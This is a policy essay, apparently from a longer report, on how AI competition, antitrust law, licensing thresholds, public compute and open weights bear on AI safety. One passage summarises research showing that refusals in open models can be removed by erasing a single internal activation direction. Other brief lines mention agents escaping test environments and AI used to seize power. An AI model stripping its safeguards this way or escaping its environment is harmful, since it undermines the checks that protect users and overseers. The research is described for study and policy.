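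If each new model needed a licence, an established developer could keep selling its last model while it waited for approval, but a newcomer would have nothing to sell. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan House bill described in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), would instead license the outside organisations that assess developers. This avoids the problem unless so few assessors qualify that small developers have to queue behind large ones.

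The leading developers can also help write the rules. Anthropic's draft federal bill would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people. Developers might pay the evaluators who judge that risk, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. These provisions would protect developers of every size from the government rather than keep start-ups out of the market, so a rule shaped to suit developers can be too weak as well as too demanding.

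### Rules that spare small developers

Thresholds partly address the concern that safety rules entrench the largest developers, because they limit who must comply. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and only developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and it requires evaluations and incident reports for such models.

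An H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. If renting one costs $2 an hour, reaching the Californian threshold would cost about $140 million and reaching the European one about $14 million. DeepSeek's V3 would fall below both, since its final training run cost less than $6 million. Compute thresholds therefore exempt small firms but can also exempt a capable model trained cheaply. A revenue threshold exempts a developer that has raised billions from investors but has few sales.

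A sharp threshold also gives a firm a reason to stay below it. Suppose the extra duties cost $20 million a year and a developer keeps 20 cents of each additional dollar of revenue. Growing past the $500 million threshold would leave it worse off until its revenue reached $600 million. The Frontier Act would base audits on a company's revenue and resources, which would avoid this problem if the requirements rise gradually.

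The frontier laws are too new for anyone to know what they cost firms of different sizes. According to Tam's *United States*, SB 53 took effect in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

Privacy law offers a rough comparison. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the technology suppliers of more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for EU visitors. They dropped small suppliers more readily than large ones, and concentration rose by 17%. Most of the change had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising. The law did not exempt small suppliers, but they lost business because websites thought large suppliers were safer. Businesses could avoid small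 AI developers for the same reason, even if the law exempted them.

Leading developers can also have a less selfish reason to want regulation. In Gan's model, under a common rule, developers can accept delays that none would choose alone. Asking for both safety rules and an antitrust exemption is consistent, since either a law or an agreement among developers could relieve the pressure to hurry. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports, however, that Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both.

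A rule's thresholds help show why a large developer supports it. SB 53 spares start-ups, so fear of small competitors is an unlikely reason for Anthropic's support. Anthropic more likely wanted to hold OpenAI and Google to the same standard. A ban on open weights would deserve more suspicion, because it would remove some of the leaders' cheapest competitors, whatever their size.

### When a safeguard shuts out rivals

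A developer can also limit competition by deciding who may use its technology. Anthropic sells Claude to companies that make coding tools and competes with them through its own tool, Claude Code. Economists call it vertical foreclosure when a supplier in this position gives its rivals worse terms or refuses to supply them.

Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models the choice. Slower or less reliable service for rivals sends some of their customers to the supplier's own product. It also drives some rivals away, which costs the supplier their access fees. In the model, the supplier discriminates if

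*α* × *m* × *S* × (1 − *S* + *s*) > *f*

Here *α* is the share of a product's quality that comes from the AI model, *m* is the supplier's profit margin on its own product, *S* is that product's market share and *s* is each rival's share. *f* is the extra fee income from slightly better service to rivals. If *α* is 0.75, *m* is 0.5, *S* is 40% and *s* is 5%, the left side is about 0.10, so discrimination is profitable only if *f* is smaller than that. *f* is larger when rivals can easily switch to another supplier, so those rivals are better protected.

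Besanson's comparison of real companies deserves little weight. It puts the difference between the service Google gives itself and the service it gives rivals at 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, but with the paper's own formula and baseline values, the difference could not exceed about 0.08, though Besanson describes the figures as illustrations rather than estimates.

In the paper, a supplier gains more from withholding its best model when that model is much better than the one on general sale and when more customers have to do without it. For Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026, Besanson put the difference in hacking ability at 25–40% and the share of excluded customers at 95%. Multiplying the two gives 0.24 to 0.38, above the 0.2 at which regulators would take a closer look.

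The same restriction can also be a safeguard. It is worthwhile if the expected harm to outsiders that it prevents is larger than what customers and rivals lose. For example, if an open release would cause $10 billion of expected harm and the restriction prevents 60% of it, the restriction is worth up to $6 billion in losses to customers and rivals. Once a rival sells a similar model to anyone who asks, the restriction prevents almost none of that harm and mainly shuts out competitors.

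Regulators can't observe *G* directly, so Besanson proposes a test based on conduct. The developer must publish its reason for the restriction in advance. It must also admit everyone with a comparable legitimate need, including competitors, and publish the technical conditions for a wider release and review them regularly.

Besanson judged that Anthropic passed because it had stated its purpose, admitted Google and Microsoft as partners, and promised a wider release once its safeguards were ready. That release followed in June. The verdict on the second condition is generous, because Anthropic had about a dozen partners and more than 300,000 business customers, many of which also had software to defend. Admitting Google and Microsoft is good evidence that Anthropic was not shutting out its largest rivals, but we learn little from it about how small ones fared.

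A developer that withholds a model can lose its advantage before releasing it, because rivals can build their own. By Anthropic's account, a Chinese model had nearly caught up with Mythos by October. Besanson's further claim that the advantage lasts until the developer chooses to release the model is therefore too strong.

### Why a joint pause is suspect

Rivals who agree to slow down face a different body of law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

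*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists forms of cooperation ranging from joint testing and incident reports to shared compute and coordinated pauses. Coordinated pauses are the hardest to defend under antitrust law. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that developers that jointly hold back products are restricting output, which is one of the things the Sherman Act exists to prevent.

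An agreement among developers to slow down may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court held that competitors can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is unreasonable. Developers would have a better case if they could show that a short pause made a product safer and so more attractive to buyers. That argument is weakest for precautions that mainly protect people other than the buyers.

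Anthropic's training delay and Meta's delay of Muse raise no such problem, because each company slowed down on its own, without an agreement. In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but Felstead points out that the other developer would presumably have to consent to the help, which could turn the promise into an agreement.

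Exchanging technical information carries much less antitrust risk than exchanging commercial plans. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. According to Mondaq, the statement covers technical material, such as attack signatures and defences, but not prices, output, customers or strategic plans. A developer can probably tell a rival how its agents escaped from a test environment, but telling the rival when it will release its next model is much riskier.

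Unclear law can deter companies from cooperation that the courts would allow. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only models already on sale, and Felstead suspects that fear of regulators was one reason. The lost benefit is hard to see because, as the International Center for Law & Economics told the agencies, it lies in projects that companies never start. Just Security adds that legal reviews burden start-ups more. Leaving the law unclear therefore also imposes a fixed cost that favours large developers.

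### The subscribers' suit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of all paying subscribers. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, mainly on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported it (Huamani 2026: *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). In effect, the plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptances. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

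CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the plaintiffs' central argument, that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous." This closely follows the Supreme Court's reasoning in the engineers' case. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, they also accept that AI development should slow down for safety, but object to the companies arranging the slowdown privately.

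The case was still at an early stage in November. SpaceXAI had tried to move its part of the joint case to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate SpaceXAI's part (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling does not settle whether the companies ever made an agreement.

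A suit over memory chips in the same federal district gives some idea of what the plaintiffs need. On 14 November a judge let consumers pursue Samsung, SK hynix and Micron for allegedly restricting supply. The companies had argued that rivals naturally watch each other like hawks, but the judge said the allegations were closer to "hawks flying in formation", according to The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead* (2026). The consumers alleged simultaneous production cuts, while an earlier suit against the same companies had failed.

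The AI developers barely coordinated. They issued their statements on the same day but named no common date or length for a pause. New models kept coming out, and Anthropic and OpenAI paused at different times. This lack of coordination made their restraint less useful for safety, but it is also their best defence in court.

Even a weak antitrust suit can deter cooperation, because plaintiffs who win collect three times their loss. If ten million subscribers each proved a loss of $1 a month for six months, the companies would owe $180 million instead of $60 million. Google could easily pay that, but a small developer might decline to join a safety agreement rather than take the risk.

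### A waiver, a bill or clearer guidance

In a September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate safety talks between developers, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to start work. Their positions conflict less than they seem to, since OpenAI can give outside evaluators access without a waiver but would need one to safely agree on a release date with Anthropic.

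Current and former antitrust enforcers from both parties mostly side with OpenAI. According to Mondaq, Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse" and proposed another way to structure the talks. Some smaller technology companies have also asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest ones, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

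Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, had already introduced a bill containing an exemption in July, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) presents it mainly as a defence against foreign distillation and other threats to national security. Besides information sharing, the bill also protects agreements to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI.

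| Term of the bill | Sharing information or assistance | Agreeing to delay or limit AI |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | Almost exclusively to address listed security risks, such as weapons, loss of control and theft by hostile states | Almost exclusively to reduce the same risks |
| Notice | None | Written notice to the Justice Department beforehand |
| Who must prove good faith and purpose | The companies | The companies |
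| Express ban on price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts | Yes | No |

The last row is the most worrying because companies could agree to limit the use of AI as well as its development, which might include refusing to serve certain customers. The requirement of a safety purpose would prevent many abuses, but the bill's explicit warning against boycotts doesn't cover agreements to limit use.

An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), gave more weight to competition. It required companies to notify the FTC as well, and either agency could remove the protection if it found that they were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts." The Senate bill leaves out the FTC. If the companies prove their good faith and purpose, the Justice Department can get an injunction only by showing that the agreement would probably increase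 security risks overall. An agreement that made AI slightly safer but greatly harmed competition could therefore survive.

The notices would also stay secret. Besanson's test would require developers to publish their reasons, admit others fairly and set conditions for ending the restriction. The Senate bill requires them to state a reason only to the Justice Department, and has no rule on who may join or when a delay must end. Adding Besanson's requirements to the bill would address much of the worry that developers would form a group that excludes others.

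The bill was in the Judiciary Committee at last report (PolicySoup, *S. 5105*, 2026). Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The Association for Competitive Technology, a trade group, endorsed the Schiff-Banks bill as limited to good-faith work (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

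Felstead proposes other routes, such as amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which places joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, so Congress would have to add an exception for pauses tied to a specific danger, with a time limit and a review. Felstead also suggests copying the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts the exchange of information about cyber threats from antitrust law. A similar exemption would protect information sharing but not a pause, and ArcaMax reported in June that the 2015 law's long-term renewal was held up in Congress.

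Regulators could act sooner. They withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and are writing new ones, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked them to define safe harbours for AI safety and cybersecurity work, and the Mercatus Center wanted clearer guidance on safety testing. Developers can also ask the Justice Department for a business review, which explains how it would apply the law to a specific plan. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for coordination than the debate suggests.

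For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in November whether competitors that slow or coordinate new capabilities for safety need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. The Chamber is a business lobby and the experts were a small panel of its own contributors, so their answers are informed opinion but may not represent the profession. They are consistent with what current and former enforcers say.

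### Europe and Britain

EU law also bans agreements that restrict competition, but it has a written exception for those that bring technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit and don't eliminate competition. According to a 2023 regulation quoted by Felstead, joint research is most likely to bring progress when the partners have complementary skills. The regulation automatically exempts research agreements between competitors only if their combined market share is at most 25%, and it doesn't exempt limits on output. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini together have about 90% of consumer use, so their makers would have to show that any agreement between them meets the exception's conditions. The AI Act reduces the need for such an agreement by setting some common safety duties.

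British competition law is similar, but its treatment of climate agreements is a useful precedent. In 2023 the Competition and Markets Authority said that when it judged agreements to fight climate change, it would count benefits to everyone in the UK, not only to the buyers of the product. The guidance doesn't cover AI. If it did, developers could defend an agreement on precautions against biological weapons by citing the benefit to everyone protected, most of whom will never be their customers.

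### Which cooperation is worth the risk?

| Form of cooperation | Likely gain in safety | Danger for competition |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incidents, attacks and defences | High for small developers, which can avoid failures that others have already had | Low if it excludes prices and plans |
| Testing each other's unreleased models | High, because outsiders find failures the developer missed | Moderate, since each learns what the other will release |
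| Common testing standards | Moderate, because results become comparable | Low if anyone can take part and use them, high if a few leaders write them around their own methods |
| A private agreement to pause | Potentially the highest, but easy to break in secret | High |
| A public rule on pace, with thresholds | High if regulators can enforce it | Moderate, depending on its design |

Developers should go ahead with the first of these now, and regulators could make it safer by naming it in their new guidelines. For unreleased models, an independent evaluator can find the same flaws without revealing release plans to a competitor. A private pause has the strongest safety case in the race models, but it is the hardest option to defend legally. If developers believe the danger justifies a pause, a public body should set the terms, because the companies have an interest in who may join and how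 long it lasts.

The design of a slowdown also determines whether the leading firm keeps its lead. Suppose the leader is four months ahead of a follower and both normally advance at the same speed. If both stop for six months, the leader is still four months ahead when they resume. If the rule instead bars both from exceeding the leader's present capability, the follower catches up in four months. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days after training is closer to the first design, and OpenAI's proposed limits on capability are closer to the second.

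A ceiling therefore does less to entrench the leader, but when it rises, several developers start from the same position, which is when Armstrong and colleagues expect them to take the fewest precautions. Raising it in small steps, each tied to evidence of safety, would give them less to gain from rushing. A developer that had bought chips during the wait could still move fastest once the rule allowed it.

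## Would spreading compute and data more widely make development safer?

A slowdown limits what developers may do with the chips they have. Governments can also change who has chips and data. Wider access could mean that more companies can train frontier models, more outsiders can test and study them, or a public body builds its own. A policy can bring about one of these without the others, and the three have very different effects on safety.

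### Opening the cloud, chip and data markets

Competition authorities want new firms to be able to challenge the largest ones. In July 2025, an inquiry at Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Amazon and Microsoft each held up to 40% of the British cloud market and that customers rarely switched providers, according to Mondaq's *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions* (2026). The inquiry recommended investigating both under a law that lets the CMA set special rules for very powerful firms, but the CMA's board chose to negotiate instead. On 16 October 2026, the CMA announced that the two companies had started connecting their data centres with rivals' and no longer charged customers for moving their data to another provider. The CMA could still open a formal investigation.

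The authority also proposed using its special powers over Microsoft's business software, partly to find out whether other AI tools can compete fairly with Microsoft's Copilot. The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip* reports that Microsoft disputes the findings. The authority must decide by February 2027.

In the United States, the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examined OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. FTC staff warned that a cloud company might give its partner's competitors less access to compute, and that the contracts make it harder for the partner to leave. They also said that cloud companies learn about their partners' models, finances and customers, which could help them build competing products. The report proposed no remedies. Two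 lawyers, Weber and Levesque (2025), thought the report's importance was uncertain under a new administration that stresses American dominance in AI. According to Kim's *2 Microsoft Matters Could Help Shape AI Antitrust Outlook* (2026), the FTC has also been investigating whether Microsoft locks in customers through its licences and the AI features in its office software.

*Avis n° 26-A-05* (2026), from France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, examines the market for agents that companies build on top of models. It found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of this market worldwide in May. A newcomer can enter by building on someone else's model, but struggles to grow without a phone operating system, office suite or messaging app through which to reach users. The authority wants users to be able to take their data with them when they change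 agents. It also suggests that the European Commission consider regulating the cloud marketplaces where developers sell access to their models. In June the Commission had ordered Meta to keep WhatsApp open to competing AI assistants while it investigates.

Few of these measures would create another frontier developer. The text for a large training run, say 15 trillion tokens, takes up about 60 terabytes, and moving it at 9 cents a gigabyte would cost $5,400. Abolishing that fee would do little for Anthropic, which has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon. The French proposals mostly help firms that rent or download a model. Those firms don't compete to build the next one, and easier switching strengthens market discipline. However, a rule that guaranteed newcomers a share of the best chips could add a frontier developer.

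#### What the authorities leave out

Choi and colleagues noted that none of the reports on AI they looked at, published by the Portuguese, French, British and Japanese authorities in 2023 and 2024, had systematically examined how competition affects safety. They suggest that the authorities may consider safety outside their remit, or may care more about keeping their countries in the global race.

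The later reports have not filled this gap. Neither the FTC's report nor the French opinion has a heading on the safety of models. The Autorité de la concurrence's *AI agents*, in its summary of the opinion, mentions security mainly as a limit on how open technical standards should be. The FTC could connect safety and competition, because it enforces both consumer protection and competition law. It was reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic that autumn (Deutscher, 2026, *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks*).

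The authorities do have a good safety argument, which is resilience. If hospitals and banks all rely on a few AI systems, one flaw could disrupt them simultaneously. For example, if every hospital uses the same model, and that model has a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year, all the hospitals are affected together in 1% of years. If they split equally among ten independently built models that are just as reliable, at least one model fails in almost 10% of years, but each failure affects only a tenth of the hospitals.

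Variety among models therefore helps when the worst outcome is all of them failing at once, but it increases the risk when a single failure is enough to cause disaster, as with a model that helps someone start an epidemic. The models also have to be different from one another, and ten companies that adapt the same open-weight model will share most of its flaws.

Vipra and Korinek give the case against more developers. They argue that a monopoly held by a responsible developer would be better than breakneck competition, because society would have time to understand the technology and regulate it. They also cite safety researchers who think a small number of developers is easier to monitor. The monopoly argument depends on the developer being responsible, but companies win markets through speed and money. SpaceXAI, for example, had more compute than nearly any company in the world and one of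 the lowest safety grades.

### Computing power for outside researchers

Public computing programmes have far less computing power than the leading developers. The table shows how long each would need to perform 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, if each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

| Resource | Chips comparable to an H100 | Time for 10^26 operations |
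|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, the largest machine in the UK's AI Research Resource | 5,448 | 17 months |
| US National AI Research Resource, pilot as launched in 2024 | A few thousand, spread over several machines | More than a year and a half |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | 1.7 million | 40 hours |

CalCompute, California's planned public cloud, is not in the table because SB 53 only set up a group to design it, with a report due by 1 January 2027. The British government intends to expand its resource twentyfold by 2030. Twenty machines the size of Isambard would still have less than a tenth of the compute that Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

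These programmes can't train a frontier model, but much safety research doesn't require training one. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. Testing a 70-billion-parameter model on a million attempted jailbreaks, at 2,000 tokens each, takes about 3 × 10^20 operations, or three millionths of the operations used in the training run in the table. A hundred chips could do this in two hours, or within a day at a tenth of their usual speed.

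Both programmes support this kind of work. In its first call for proposals, the American pilot sought projects on safe and trustworthy AI, including ways to test systems, interpret what they have learned and make them harder to attack. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute has priority access to the national machines.

Outsiders mostly lack access to the models themselves. More public chips would not let a university look inside Claude or GPT-6.2. OpenAI offered researchers in the American pilot up to $1 million in credits for work on safety and social effects, but credits only let them send questions and read the answers, and the developer decides what to offer. Embedded evaluators can see far more, but there are only a handful of them.

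Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that open models and public compute each fail without the other. If only the weights are open, auditing is left to whoever owns enough chips, and if the public owns the chips but the best models stay closed, the officials who allocate access become the new gatekeepers. Lovén proposes tying the two together, for instance by requiring any project on a public machine to publish its weights. That rule would suit research on modest models, but a project that built a model with dangerous abilities could not keep its weights private.

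### What open weights give researchers and attackers

A researcher who has a model's weights can read its internal signals as it works, change them and observe the effects, and deliberately retrain the model to misbehave. Other researchers can repeat the experiment years later on exactly the same model, which they can't do with a commercial service that changes or disappears. Canale, for example, needed open models in many sizes to measure how safety work grows with model size.

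The same access also lets people remove safeguards. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models and found that whether a model refuses a request depends largely on one pattern in its internal activity. Erasing the pattern made the models stop refusing harmful requests but otherwise work much as before, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This finding advances our understanding of how safety training works and shows how shallow that training can be. Anyone with the weights and a few suitable chips can use the method, and the developer will never see it happen.

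Outsiders have used open models to look for safeguards that are harder to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) left texts related to biological weapons out of the training data, so that the model had no such knowledge to unlock. Their 6.9-billion-parameter models resisted further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, which was over ten times better than methods applied after training. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the question, so an attacker with a good search tool could get around part of the protection. Nobody knows whether the method would work as well on a much larger model, which might deduce the missing knowledge.

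Experts disagree less about open weights than they once did. Developers, academics and advocacy groups agreed at a meeting that open models are a positive and lasting part of the field but also bring risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). They left many governance questions unresolved. Models have become much more capable since then, which increases both the potential benefits and the risks of open models.

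Whether to release a model's weights depends mainly on how much risk the release would add, and nobody can recall the weights if the developer misjudges that risk. This favours publishing models whose abilities outsiders have already tested, and giving vetted researchers private access to the newest models first.

Open weights also have a limited effect on the race. In Gan's model, immediate publication of every capability finding would end the race, but developers usually publish weights without the methods behind them, and the leading American companies don't publish their best models at all. Publishing weights therefore helps followers catch up but still leaves the leader with a reason to hurry.

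### Models built with public money

Switzerland has the clearest example of a public developer. In September 2025 two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model in two sizes. They published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data, which excludes websites whose owners had objected. Researchers can therefore check whether an odd behaviour came from the training data, which is impossible with most commercial models.

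Apertus is far from the frontier. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token, training took about 6 × 10^24 operations, a sixteenth of the Californian threshold. A public developer that far behind puts no competitive pressure on frontier developers, and its models can't show how the most capable systems fail.

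Spreading compute more widely would cost a great deal. The European Union wants to raise €20 billion for "AI gigafactories", according to the French competition authority's opinion. Anthropic's commitments alone come to about $106 billion a year until 2030. Lovén warns that national programmes of this kind tend to end up serving a few favoured suppliers.

A public developer that did reach the frontier could slow its rivals if it credibly put safety before speed, as in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. But public ownership doesn't guarantee that it would put safety first. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to win the race to AGI. A government that sees AI as a race to win may cut more corners than a company would, since customers can't leave it and courts often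 can't hold it liable.

### One project or several?

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) go further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposing to replace the competing developers with one joint project. Member states would run the only facility in the world allowed to build advanced AI, though companies could still make narrower systems. The facility could halt after an alarming test without falling behind a rival, and there would be only one set of weights to guard and one site to inspect. Its staff would not have to guess what a rival was hiding, the uncertainty that makes restraint so fragile in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether the plan is politically feasible.

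Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, researchers at the think tank Forethought, examined a more modest version in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Merging the Western developers would end the race between them and pool their compute. The five American developers that Epoch AI covers together had 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, three and a half times as many as OpenAI alone. The merged project could use the resulting lead to take more precautions. But China might see it as a military threat and speed up, so Hadshar and Davidson thought the effect on racing was unclear.

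They object mainly to the concentration of power. If one organisation controlled the most capable AI, customers and smaller countries would have no alternative supplier. A few people at the top might use AI systems that obey only them to take over a company or a state, without the cooperation of thousands of staff or soldiers. When there are several developers, they can check each other. In 2026 Amazon told officials about a flaw in Anthropic's safeguards, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models. A researcher who resigns in protest can also work for a competitor, which gives the protest some force. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively concluded that centralising would do more harm than good.

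Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, makes the same point about power from a commercial angle. He objected to Amodei's antitrust waiver because the rules for AI "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Cohere would lose if its larger rivals coordinated, but that doesn't make Gomez wrong. A constitutional version of the argument is that a private company under government supervision can do something drastic only if both its managers and the government allow it, while a state project needs only the state's approval.

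How dangerous one thinks racing is largely decides which side looks stronger. Let *A* be the chance of catastrophe with several developers and *a* the chance with one project, and let *b* be the chance that whoever controls the project seizes power with it. If a seizure of power is as bad as a catastrophe, and could not happen with several developers, one project is better when

*b* < (*A* − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a*)

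The first three rows below take their chances of catastrophe from Gan's scenarios, and the last row uses invented ones.

| With several developers | With one project | One project is better if the chance of a seizure of power is below |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6%, if it moves at the pace of a common rule | 73% |
| 75% | 53%, if it still races one foreign rival | 47% |
| 25% | 4%, at the pace of a common rule | 22% |
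| 5% | 2% | 3% |

The more likely someone thinks racing is to end in disaster, the more risk of tyranny they can accept to stop it. Someone who puts the danger at 5% can accept hardly any. The formula overstates the case for a single project in one way, because Gan's 6% and 4% come from three developers that obey a common rule. If governments can enforce such a rule, they get the same reduction in danger while keeping the developers separate.

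The case for one project therefore depends on separate developers being harder to control. This is doubtful within one country, since a government strong enough to merge its largest companies could presumably inspect them instead. It is more plausible between countries, because each would have its own people inside a shared facility. But every member would also need to know that nobody was training a rival model elsewhere, which would mean finding hidden data centres and tracking large shipments of chips. A treaty that let several developers continue at a fixed pace would need much the same inspections.
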